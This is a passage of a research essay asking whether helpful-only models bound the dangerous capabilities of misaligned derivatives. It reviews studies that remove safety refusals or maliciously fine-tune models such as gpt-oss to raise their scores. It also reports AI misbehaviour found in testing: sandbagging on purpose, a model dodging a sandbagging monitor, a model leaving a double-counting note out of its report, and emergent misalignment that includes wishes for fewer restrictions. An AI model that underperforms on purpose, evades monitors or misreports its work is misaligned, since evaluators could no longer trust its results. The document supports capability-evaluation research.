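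A scaffold can do the same job when the model ignores its instructions. Suppose the less persistent model in the table gives up at 1% of steps, but a scaffold gets it back to useful work nine times out of ten. The chance of giving up for good then falls to 0.1% per step, and the model gets through 300 steps 74% of the time. Restarting is much less efficient. With a 5% chance of finishing each time, the model would need about 27 independent attempts for the same 74% chance of finishing at least once.

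*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is a cybersecurity benchmark that gives a model one of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs, and tests how far the model can get in turning it into an attack. Software checks which of 16 capabilities the model has demonstrated, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choice. Lee and Brumley allowed up to 300 turns, each with a round of thinking and one use of a tool. They also coached the models partway through, which could help or hurt, depending on the model.

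Encouragement made a small difference for Opus 5, which averaged 9.62 capabilities when Anthropic let it stop early and 10.14 when the test software prompted it to keep trying.

The difference was much larger in experiments by Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*. They gave two openly available models up to 2,000 turns, and in over 90% of runs the model stopped with turns left. On 21 of the flaws, one of the models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, demonstrated 32.4% of the capabilities across three runs per flaw. It reached 53.3% when they prompted it to continue and let it restart from summaries when its working memory filled up. It reached 67.0% when they also restarted it whenever it began stopping often and had its summaries record as unproven any claim that a goal was impossible.

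Kang and colleagues used the same weights throughout, so they more than doubled the score without giving the model a goal of its own. This supports the reply about instructions, but also the objection that tests give only a lower bound. A developer that ended each run when the model first stopped would have recorded less than half the score the model could reach.

Encouragement had diminishing returns. The other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Over the same period, the share of turns in which it tried to stop rose from 1.0% to 41.9%. The chance of giving up is not constant, at least for a model that software keeps sending back to work.

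An instruction to continue may also fail to make a model use all its skills. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use their abilities towards a goal stated in the prompt. They first tested each skill separately and calculated how well the model would do if it used those skills fully in a larger task. They then compared its actual performance with this estimate and with random choices:

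goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random).

If a model would build a 15 cm tower by choosing randomly and a 19 cm tower by fully using its abilities, but actually built an 18 cm tower, its goal-directedness would be 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. Models could improve their estimates by measuring repeatedly. When measuring was only part of a larger task, they measured less often and most of them chose worse blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below what its separate skills should have allowed.

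These models were from 2025 or earlier and were tested on simple puzzles, so more recent models may be more thorough. Everitt and colleagues also tested only goals given in the prompt. They note that training can give a model other aims, such as finishing quickly, which may compete with the task. Their result is evidence that a short encouraging prompt isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a misaligned goal would do better.

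Persistence is probably easier to supply from outside than other parts of motivation. A scaffold can detect that a model has stopped and prompt it to continue, but it can't as easily detect that the model has overlooked an unlocked server. METR's researchers found in 2025 that agents still seemed to struggle when they had to look for relevant information. If having its own goal makes a model search more widely, testers may find that effect hard to reproduce with an instruction.

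### What each side would have to show

To defend the ceiling against the objection about tests, developers would need to train a range of misaligned derivatives by the methods they consider plausible, then try to raise the derivatives' scores with the same prompts, tools and number of attempts they used for the helpful-only model. If no derivative scored higher than the helpful-only model on new questions, the ceiling would look reliable for that kind of training. A single derivative that repeatedly scored higher would refute the strict claim, provided its training had not included the dangerous skill. Refuting the looser claim would require a large gain, or a small one that crossed a danger threshold.

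Settling the dispute about motivation requires long tasks. Defenders would have to show that a helpful-only model with strong instructions and a good scaffold does as well over hundreds of steps as a derivative that wants the outcome. Critics would have to find a derivative that, using the same scaffold as the helpful-only model, matches it on short tests and beats it on long ones. Telling success rates of 5% and 74% apart would not take many runs. If the rates were 40% and 50%, a good chance of detecting the difference would require nearly 400 runs of each model, which could be very expensive when each run takes a day.

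Even if the misaligned derivative clearly outperformed the helpful-only model, there would be some doubt about the cause, because training a model to pursue any goal over many steps might make it more persistent. The researchers could check this by giving a third model the same amount of training towards a harmless goal. If the third model did as well as the derivative on the dangerous tasks when asked, testers could use similar training to raise the ceiling. If only the derivative improved, that would be good evidence that its own goal was responsible.

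## Whether helpful-only models show everything they can do

The argument for the upper bound assumes that only refusals hide a model's ability in a test. But the training that removes refusals could also damage the model or give it habits that lower its scores, and a model might underperform on purpose. Any of these would widen the elicitation gap, *g*.

### How much ability returns

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what changes when openly available models lose their refusals. They used five Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed refusals from some copies by fine-tuning them on 51 harmful requests with full answers, and from others by refusal ablation, which edits the weights to suppress the internal activity that accompanies a refusal.

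To estimate how dangerous each copy was, they multiplied two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on multiple-choice questions × share of harmful requests answered.

The multiple-choice questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Among the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%. Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of harmful biology requests, while the altered copies answered up to 95%. If a model with 85% accuracy went from answering 5% of these requests to answering 95%, its score on the combined measure would rise from about 0.04 to about 0.81.

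The steady accuracy seems to support the premise, since the original models already had the knowledge and only refused to share it, but it is weak evidence of how well the altered copies can use that knowledge in a full answer. The same was true of the steady accuracy in the earlier experiments by Bowen and colleagues. Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy by taking whichever of the four answer letters the model rated most probable, even if it would have refused when answering freely. Refusals could not lower the original scores, so removing them could not raise the scores.

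The combined measure assumes that a model answers dangerous open questions as accurately as harmless multiple-choice ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure will be too high if models do worse on the dangerous questions. Guessing also inflates it. With four options, a model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 85% on average.

They also asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model judge the replies. The fine-tuned copies typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, a loss that had not shown up in the multiple-choice scores. The loss was smaller in larger models. The copies with refusal ablation did about as well as the originals. Fine-tuning on harmless examples caused similar losses, so the damage probably came from the fine-tuning itself and not from learning to comply.

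A loss of that size could make a ceiling much too low. Suppose a safety-trained model could answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses half of them, regardless of difficulty, so it scores 40%. A fine-tuned copy never refuses, but fine-tuning has lowered its accuracy by 15 points, so it scores 65%. If the developer takes the higher score as the ceiling, a misaligned derivative that someone trained more carefully could exceed it, scoring 75% with only the skills the model had from the start. Counting refusals as successes, as OpenAI does, would avoid this mistake, because the safety-trained model's 40% correct and 50% refused would give an upper bound of 90%.

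Testers can look for this damage by giving both versions harmless questions from the same field. If the helpful-only version does 15 points worse on those, it has probably lost a similar amount on the dangerous ones. Testers can also remove refusals from two copies of the model by different methods. If the copies then score very differently on the dangerous questions, at least one of them isn't showing all it can do.

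These models date from 2024, and the losses were smaller in larger models, so a leading developer that retrains a much larger model may lose very little. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the work, Dombrowski and colleagues caution that their datasets are small and may not fully reveal a model's dangerous capabilities.

### What else changes when a model stops refusing

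*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, 2026) examined five existing helpful-only models. Three were Anthropic's, based on Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx 32B, which is a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and a Qwen3.5 model with refusal ablation.

They tested whether the models still refused harmful requests, whether they stood by their answers afterwards, whether they would follow an instruction to be careful, and how they responded to users with delusions. They also looked for sandbagging and for signs of broader misalignment. The main defects differed from model to model:

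| Helpful-only version | Main defects |
|---|---|
| Jinx 32B | Severe misalignment; regret after complying; agreement with delusions |
| Qwen3.5 with refusal ablation | Some misalignment; agreement with delusions |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Occasional misalignment; agreement with delusions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Leftover refusals; regret after complying |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | A few leftover refusals; agreement with delusions; more sandbagging than the safety-trained version |

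Leftover refusals are the easiest of these to deal with, because testers can see and count them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3-mini also kept refusing requests on some subjects, though it was often easier to persuade than the ordinary version.

Other trained behaviors lower a score without producing a refusal. Alibaba trains its Qwen models not to answer questions on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. After refusal ablation, the Qwen3.5 model no longer refused these questions, but it often gave extremely pro-party answers that played down human rights concerns. A tester who counted only refusals might have concluded that the model's answers reflected its full knowledge. If a developer had trained a model to give vague or misleading answers about weapons,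 removing its refusals might leave that behavior in place too.

When users questioned Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 about harmful answers they had just given, the models often disowned the answers as inappropriate. Khursheed and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not learned their new behaviour very deeply. Disowning an answer afterwards makes no difference to a test of single questions, but the same tendency might matter in a project that takes hours, where a model rereads its earlier work and could then stop or leave something out.

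Helpful-only models might also score lower on some tests if they agree with users' delusions. In a trial with human participants, someone may propose a procedure that cannot work. A model that has learned never to refuse a user may go along with it, and the testers could mistake the participant's failure for a lack of knowledge in the model.

Most of the models also helped with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. Their training seems to have disabled refusal without teaching them to follow every instruction. This doesn't make their scores too low, because a model that helps against instructions is still showing what it can do. But they weren't the perfectly obedient models that people tend to imagine when they argue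 for the ceiling.

### Where the defects come from

Khursheed and colleagues also trained their own helpful-only models, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They trained the models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, and mixed in mathematics problems to preserve general abilities. The new models showed many of the same defects, including regret, excessive agreement with users and poor response to system prompts. The Haiku and Qwen models also became somewhat misaligned, generally more so as training went on.

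In a control experiment, Khursheed and colleagues replaced the harmful examples with the same quantity of harmless ones. The resulting models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment, so the content of the compliance examples seems to have caused the change in character. However, the loss of answer quality in the experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues also occurred with harmless examples, so a developer may have to check for both problems.

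Starting from a base model does not avoid the problem. Khursheed and colleagues taught several open base models to follow instructions using only transcripts about harmless mathematics. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some of them often refused harmful requests without being trained to. They may have picked this up in pretraining, since the internet now contains many conversations in which an AI assistant refuses. So a developer that repeats the post-training without the harmlessness part may still get a model that refuses. When Khursheed and colleagues then trained base models to comply, the resulting models were often more misaligned than those made from a finished safety-trained model.

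Some results are more reassuring for testers. Training in English also made the models comply with harmful requests in Chinese, so a developer may not need training examples in every language. Khursheed and colleagues looked for hidden reluctance in their versions of one Qwen model by measuring internal activity associated with different emotions. Activity linked to guilt and desperation was stronger during harmful answers than during harmless ones, but generally weaker than activity linked to calm. The models were probably not in severe inner conflict while they complied, though a calm model could still be performing below its full ability.

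### Training a helpful-only character

Khursheed and colleagues then tried to give their models a consistent helpful-only character. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how such a model should behave, and trained the models on conversations about it as well as on harmful requests. They also trained some models on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

This reduced misalignment and regret, and made the models more likely to refuse when a system prompt told them to. In ordinary use, they still complied with nearly all harmful requests. They also continued to agree with users too much, even though some of the training was meant to prevent this. The models remained inconsistent about their identity. When Khursheed and colleagues asked the Haiku model with the synthetic documents which kind of training it had received, it often described itself as a safety-trained model.

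The training might have only taught the models to hide their misalignment in ordinary conversations. To check this, Khursheed and colleagues had the models answer harmful requests and then asked them questions designed to reveal a desire for power. The models trained on the synthetic documents became slightly more misaligned after the harmful requests, but remained much less misaligned than other helpful-only models. An informal search for other triggers found none that worked consistently.

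Most of the defects therefore seem to depend on how a developer removes refusals, and they varied greatly among the existing models. Readers can infer very little from the label "helpful-only" about how far a reported score might understate the model's ability. Publishing the leftover refusal rate and a comparison on harmless questions alongside the score would help.

### Models that are misaligned before anyone tries

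Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Researchers first described it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Teaching a model to comply with harmful requests is also narrow training on bad examples, so it could plausibly have a similar effect.

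The helpful-only model Jinx gave misaligned answers in which it told users to do dangerous or criminal things, wished for world domination and sometimes claimed to have instructions to ignore human laws. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much more rarely, and these usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so it could help users better. Khursheed and colleagues point out that such a preference could be very dangerous in a highly capable model.

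OpenAI made its helpful-only version of GPT-4o by filtering safety-related queries and refusals out of the post-training data, then rewarding the model for answering every query. Before training this model any further, Wang and colleagues gave it 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned behaviour, and it scored 7% for misalignment. The bad answers were of a few narrow kinds, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model did not seem malicious in general.

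They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Wanting more power did not count by itself, so many of Sonnet 4's answers would probably not have qualified as misaligned. The 7% so can't be compared directly with the results for the Claude models, but it shows that a developer can produce some misaligned behaviour just by making a model that answers everything.

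If the helpful-only model is already somewhat misaligned, the developer has tested something closer to a misaligned derivative than it intended to. This helps the case for treating the model's measured capability as an upper bound, because anyone who claims that misalignment itself brings out extra ability would have to explain why it had not already done so in the test.

I think these results are only weak evidence about whether a model with its own goal would be more persistent. A model that gives a villain's answer to a question about ruling the world may have no lasting goal that would affect how it works on a protein design for two days. GPT-4o's 7% is even weaker evidence, because a few prompts out of 44 could account for all of it.

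The upper-bound argument depends on a helpful-only model being a cooperative test subject with no reason to hide anything. If the training gives the model preferences of its own, such as a wish for fewer restrictions, it may have a reason to look less dangerous than it is.

Wang and colleagues also found that the starting model can affect how misaligned a model becomes in later training. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of bad advice, the helpful-only and safety-trained versions became misaligned to a similar degree. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned. They suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from answers it generates itself. Researchers who compare a model misaligned by further training with a measured capability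 ceiling should therefore report which version they started from.

### Underperforming on purpose

Khursheed and colleagues tested for sandbagging with simple arithmetic problems. They gave the model a goal in its system prompt, and the model then came across information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. If it then starts making mistakes on problems it can normally solve, it is probably underperforming deliberately.

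The helpful-only Opus 4.5 did this much more often than the safety-trained Opus 4.5. It explicitly put the goal ahead of accuracy in its written reasoning. The safety-trained version often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise, so its lower rate may partly reflect suspicion rather than a firmer commitment to doing its best. The other existing helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their safety-trained counterparts, or less.

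In one sense, the helpful-only Opus 4.5 was being obedient, because the goal came from its instructions. An ordinary dangerous-capability test gives a model no such goal, so this result alone doesn't suggest that Anthropic's published scores are too low. Testers should still be careful about what a helpful-only model can read during a test, because a file that mentions retraining or stricter safeguards might give it a reason to do badly.

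More worryingly, the models trained on synthetic documents about the helpful-only character sandbagged significantly more than either the safety-trained models or the other helpful-only models that the team tested, though they had fewer of the other defects. They occasionally sandbagged even when nobody had given them a goal, and their reasoning then referred to an imaginary one, such as making sure that the developer deployed them. Training on these documents did the most to give the models a settled character, but it also made some of their test scores less trustworthy.

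### What an audit can find

Anthropic checked 850 transcripts from Claude Opus 5's dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging. Of these, 500 came from a helpful-only snapshot's automated tests on known biological and chemical weapons, 200 from the final model's cybersecurity tests, and 150 from a nearly final snapshot's tests on AI research. A language model rated each transcript from 1 to 10 for sandbagging or general strangeness, and 18 scored above 1.

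In 16 of the 18, the model had found a way to get more points from the automatic grader in a cybersecurity or AI research test but decided not to use it, because it considered this cheating or contrary to the spirit of the task. The other two came from biosecurity tasks. In one, the model decided not to mention some limitations of its answer and possible fixes. In the other, it had trouble with its tools and, without them, gave an answer that didn't match its description. Anthropic generally saw no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

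The 16 cases are a small exception to the premise. The model did not refuse the tasks or try to look weak, but it lost points because of its scruples. A misaligned derivative with the same skills and no such scruples could have earned those points. All 16 cases were among the 350 cybersecurity and AI research transcripts, so the difference could affect up to about 5% of runs in those fields. Whether the extra points would reflect a more dangerous derivative depends on the trick. Exploiting a badly written grader is weak evidence of AI research ability, but in a cybersecurity test, finding an unintended way in may be part of the skill that testers want to measure.

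How much reassurance the audit offers about deliberate sandbagging depends on how much the grader would miss. If *n* randomly chosen transcripts contain no detected case, and the grader catches a share *d* of all cases, then with about 95% confidence

true rate of sandbagging < 3 / (*n* × *d*).

If the grader caught every case, the 500 helpful-only transcripts would put the sandbagging rate below 0.6%. If it caught only one case in ten, the limit would be 6%. At that rate, sandbagging could lower the overall score by no more than about six points, since it can only turn a run from a success into a failure. If the grader caught almost no cases, the audit would provide almost no evidence about the rate.

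Anthropic calls the audit "lightweight", and the grader could read only what the model had written. In a separate analysis, Anthropic used software that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. While auditing expenses, an early snapshot of Opus 5 found that two rules would charge the same receipt twice and wrote that it would note the overlap. The software's descriptions included the idea that a grader might be lenient, although the visible text did not mention a grader. The model then reported the double-counted total without the note. If those descriptions are accurate, a transcript can leave out the reason for a bad answer.

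### When the model can avoid detection

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, at least when OpenAI pushed it to do so. The full system card reports that accuracy on 400 questions from WMDP fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told the model to underperform. OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, and a monitor that looked for sandbagging in Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which it had underperformed, compared with nearly all for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

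OpenAI's broader monitoring system did no better. Its first layer, which reads the model's actions as well as its reasoning, caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on these questions. On a set of programming tasks, it caught 2.1% of Astra's sandbagging when the model was trying to hide it. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag in secret.

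If something similar happened in a real test, the elicitation gap would be about 16 points. A drop of that size could move a model's score from above one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds to well below it. A misaligned derivative that did not hide its ability would then easily exceed the ceiling.

But these experiments show what Astra can do when told to, and they are not evidence that it sandbags by choice. When OpenAI told it only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the monitor caught its sandbagging on WMDP about as often as before. OpenAI's alignment tests also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Opus 5's use inside the company, though a model that hid its sandbagging well would be hard to catch this way too.

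Hiding also seems harder when a task requires a lot of written reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult math problems while it worked on software, and a monitor that could see everything always detected it. But a model might need hardly any reasoning to deliberately pick a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question. So sandbagging may be hardest to detect on short knowledge questions, which are among the easiest tests to run.

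A developer can undo sandbagging without first detecting it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform well at a task only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability without the password, and it could also recover abilities hidden behind a different password. Reinforcement learning, which requires a way to grade answers but no demonstrations, also often worked.

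Those models had learned to underperform but had no reason to resist being trained out of it, so the results don't cover a model that does resist. The method also depends on the test. Testers know the answers to multiple-choice questions like the ones Astra underperformed on, so they can train the model on some and test it on the rest. For an open-ended biological design task, they may have no answer key and no one who can demonstrate the task better than the model.

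## How much capability further training adds

Training that stops a model from sandbagging recovers an ability the model already had. Further training can also teach new skills, which a ceiling measured beforehand would not include. Defenders of the ceiling therefore assume that a small amount of training adds little skill, and that testers try harder to get high scores than anyone does while making a model misaligned.

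### Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, so anyone could retrain them. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They retrained the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

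The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model ended up refusing almost none of them, and with some adjustment of the training settings it kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Stopping there would produce an ordinary helpful-only model. The later steps show how much more capability a well-funded tester can add.

In biology, they trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned and to answer questions from public and private datasets. It was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, a stronger OpenAI model, insert mistakes into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

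In cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player attacks a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text. The model had a terminal and a web browser. They blocked websites that held solutions and saved the professional-level exercises for the final test.

The main comparison model was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. The biology comparison used a helpful-only version of o3, while the cybersecurity comparison used the ordinary version because it refused only 0.7% of the time. The biology comparison also included the openly available models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

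| Step | Effect in biology | Effect in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Very large on one test, where the released model refused everything | None, because the released model never refused these tasks |
| Adding a web browser | Together with removing refusals, accounts for most of the improvement | Little, since browsing helped only 4% of the time |
| Training on the field itself | Some improvement, but still below experts at finding mistakes in protocols | Slight improvement, within the margin of error |
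| Extra computing time | None from taking a majority vote among several answers | At most four points from choosing the best of several next steps |

The first two steps reduce the elicitation gap *g* in the earlier formula, *D* − *C* = *g* + *a* − *u*, without teaching the model biology. Training on biology adds skill *a*. Wallace and colleagues think some of the improvement in biology reflected greater ability, but the first two steps account for most of it.

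### What the scores looked like

The largest change was on a test that requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on it. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts. The released model may already have known most of the answers, so those two scores alone don't show that the training gave it expert knowledge.

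The other three biology tests caused few refusals, so they measure skill better. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out, and lower than o3 on the other two. On ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in protocols, it scored below the experts' 54% even though part of the training targeted that skill. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

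Wallace and colleagues also tested whether gpt-oss lacked knowledge that an attacker could put back. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in its pretraining. Wallace and colleagues gave the same training against refusals to o4-mini, whose pretraining data had not been reduced in this way. They expected it to do better on biology than gpt-oss, but it didn't. An attacker may therefore gain little by restoring the missing documents, though Wallace and colleagues still list extra pretraining as one way to get more capability out of the model than they did.

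The cybersecurity result is cleaner evidence about added skill, because there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional-level exercises, but the difference could have been chance, and both scored below o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it had hints. A model could improve a good deal and still score zero, so those tests can't show whether the training helped.

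Most of the failures had little to do with cybersecurity. The model wasted time on slow commands, struggled with its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Its training before release had already covered this kind of general work extensively, and a few hundred more exercises from one field did not fix these faults.

Simply trying again helped less than one might expect. Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to the share of exercises that the model solved at least once in *k* attempts:

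share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α),

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and α describes how far the attempts differ from each other. If attempts were independent, α would be 1, and a model with only a 5% chance each time would reach 75% in about 27 attempts. Their estimate for gpt-oss was 367 attempts. This suggests that the model kept failing the same exercises for the same reasons. An attacker who searches public code for flaws could afford hundreds of attempts, but an intruder in a live network would risk detection with each one.

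### What this implies for the two premises

Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model more dangerous, and in cybersecurity they barely succeeded. Someone who trains a model to conceal a goal isn't trying to improve its hacking ability, so they will probably improve it less. In biology, the fine-tuned model became somewhat more capable, but its training included a lot of biology.

The result is better evidence that misalignment training brings no large gain than that it brings no gain at all, because some of the scores have margins of error several points wide. One biology test used to compare models with experts has only 52 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by about two points, and a real gain of one point would not be detectable.

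The gain from further training also depends on how much training the parent model has had. Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic change because gpt-oss had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. A developer that measures the capability ceiling on an early snapshot of a model, before most of its reinforcement learning, should expect later training to add much more.

The premise that testers put more effort into raising capability than people who make misaligned models do looks strong for gpt-oss. Its testers used specialist data, OpenAI's best internal training methods and several kinds of extra computing to raise its scores. Researchers who make misaligned models typically fine-tune a model once, briefly, on bad advice or bad code. If a developer sets the ceiling with a maliciously fine-tuned model, then to exceed it, a model misaligned by such brief fine-tuning has to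 outperform one that has already learned extra biology.

Few estimates of the upper bound involve this much work, however. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the three open models in their comparison, and they acknowledge that this underestimates those models' worst-case capability. If a model becomes misaligned by accident during its developer's main reinforcement-learning run, that run probably used far more computing power and data than any test.

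### METR's review of the method

METR reviewed the gpt-oss experiments before the release and published its account in October 2025. It looked at an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the experts, so a good score there could have put gpt-oss in the High category. METR asked OpenAI to check the test itself, and OpenAI replaced an earlier version that had overestimated performance. METR also asked for training data that looked more like the test, so OpenAI added protocols with deliberate mistakes.

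Without that recommendation, OpenAI would have measured the upper bound using a model with no extra training in the most important skill. Even with the extra training, the model scored below the experts, which is stronger evidence of limited capability than a low score without it would have been.

Other urgent recommendations were to state what resources the attacker has, to show how scores change with more computing time, and to separate refusals from real failures. METR considered five of the six urgent recommendations implemented and the other, to give clear criteria for calling a model High, only partly implemented. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from those thresholds.

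OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI adopted five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. It considered only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 working days with data it could obtain, which ruled out methods that take months to develop. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but states that its conclusions did not change.

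Without being asked, METR also raised the case of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which others could build on. The start-up might have more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and no bad intentions. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the ceiling to misaligned derivatives, because a model can become misaligned after such retraining as easily as before it, and the developer's original measurement would be little evidence of what the retrained model could do.

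### How large the elicitation gap is

The gpt-oss experiments give one estimate of how much capability testers miss when they stop at a helpful-only model. In cybersecurity, the extra methods, which included training gpt-oss on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3, added at most four points.

The gap can be much larger on other tasks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a 2024 METR finding that changing the elicitation affected results on some agentic tasks much more than changing the model version did. The audit argues that a claim about a model's capability is a claim about only one testing configuration unless it states how the testers elicited the performance.

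More recent results differ widely. Prompting Claude Opus 5 to keep trying on ExploitBench raised its average score by only about three percentage points, while Kang, Gwon and Park more than doubled MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on the same benchmark, to 67.0%, without training. A developer can't assume that the gap typical of one model applies to another.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI thought that gpt-oss probably had only a small elicitation gap in AI research, because its main training had included many software and research tasks. They relied on this judgement instead of measuring the gap with malicious fine-tuning. Their reasoning is plausible, but MiMo's result shows how much a model's score can depend on the software around it, even when its developer has trained it well.

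Someone who doubts a ceiling would probably do better to examine the tools and persistence used in the test than the effects of misalignment training. With the better scaffold, a parent model and a derivative with the same skills would both beat a badly measured ceiling by 30 points.

### Whether misalignment makes a model more or less capable

Several groups have compared misaligned models with their parent models on general tests. In the broadest comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 models. They measured capability as the average score on three tests, which covered science questions, school mathematics and following instructions. They also had two language models judge whether answers were coherent, meaning that the model had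 understood the prompt and replied meaningfully.

| Parent model | Average change in capability (points) | Average change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 | −14.2 |

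Capability fell by about 1.4 points on average across the eight models. Five improved slightly and three got worse, two of them substantially. Coherence fell in every model. In the formula, lost coherence adds to the derivative's shortfall *u*, because a model that rambles or misreads the task will solve fewer problems than its knowledge would allow.

These are averages over 13 datasets, so losses from some datasets could hide a larger gain from another. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so gains as small as one point may be due to chance. Qwen3.8-27B's steady scores are not informative either, because the training hardly affected its behaviour. The researchers suggest that its unusual architecture may have limited what their fine-tuning method could change.

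Losses in such experiments may come from the training data. Much of the data used to cause emergent misalignment consists of wrong answers, and training a model to give wrong answers might well lower its test scores. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated wrong answers from malice. They fine-tuned two models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, on questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Some copies learned from incorrect advice, and others from answers in the voice of an evil character.

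The copies that learned incorrect advice did consistently worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but showed almost no malicious intent. The copies with the evil character were much more misaligned, and their MMLU scores barely changed. At least in small models, then, misalignment and loss of knowledge can occur separately, so developers should not assume that misalignment will make a model less capable.

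*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for coherence. An earlier model, fine-tuned on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. The paper's models, fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and coherent ones about 99% of the time.

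They also found that a tiny change can make a model misaligned. They trained one small add-on in a single layer of a 48-layer model, and the add-on could shift the model's internal activity in only one direction. Between 9.5% and 21.5% of the model's answers were then misaligned, depending on the dataset. So small an addition seems unlikely to contain much new virology. It could still bring out knowledge the model already had, as fine-tuning did in the password experiments by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, but that would mean the original tests had left an elicitation gap.

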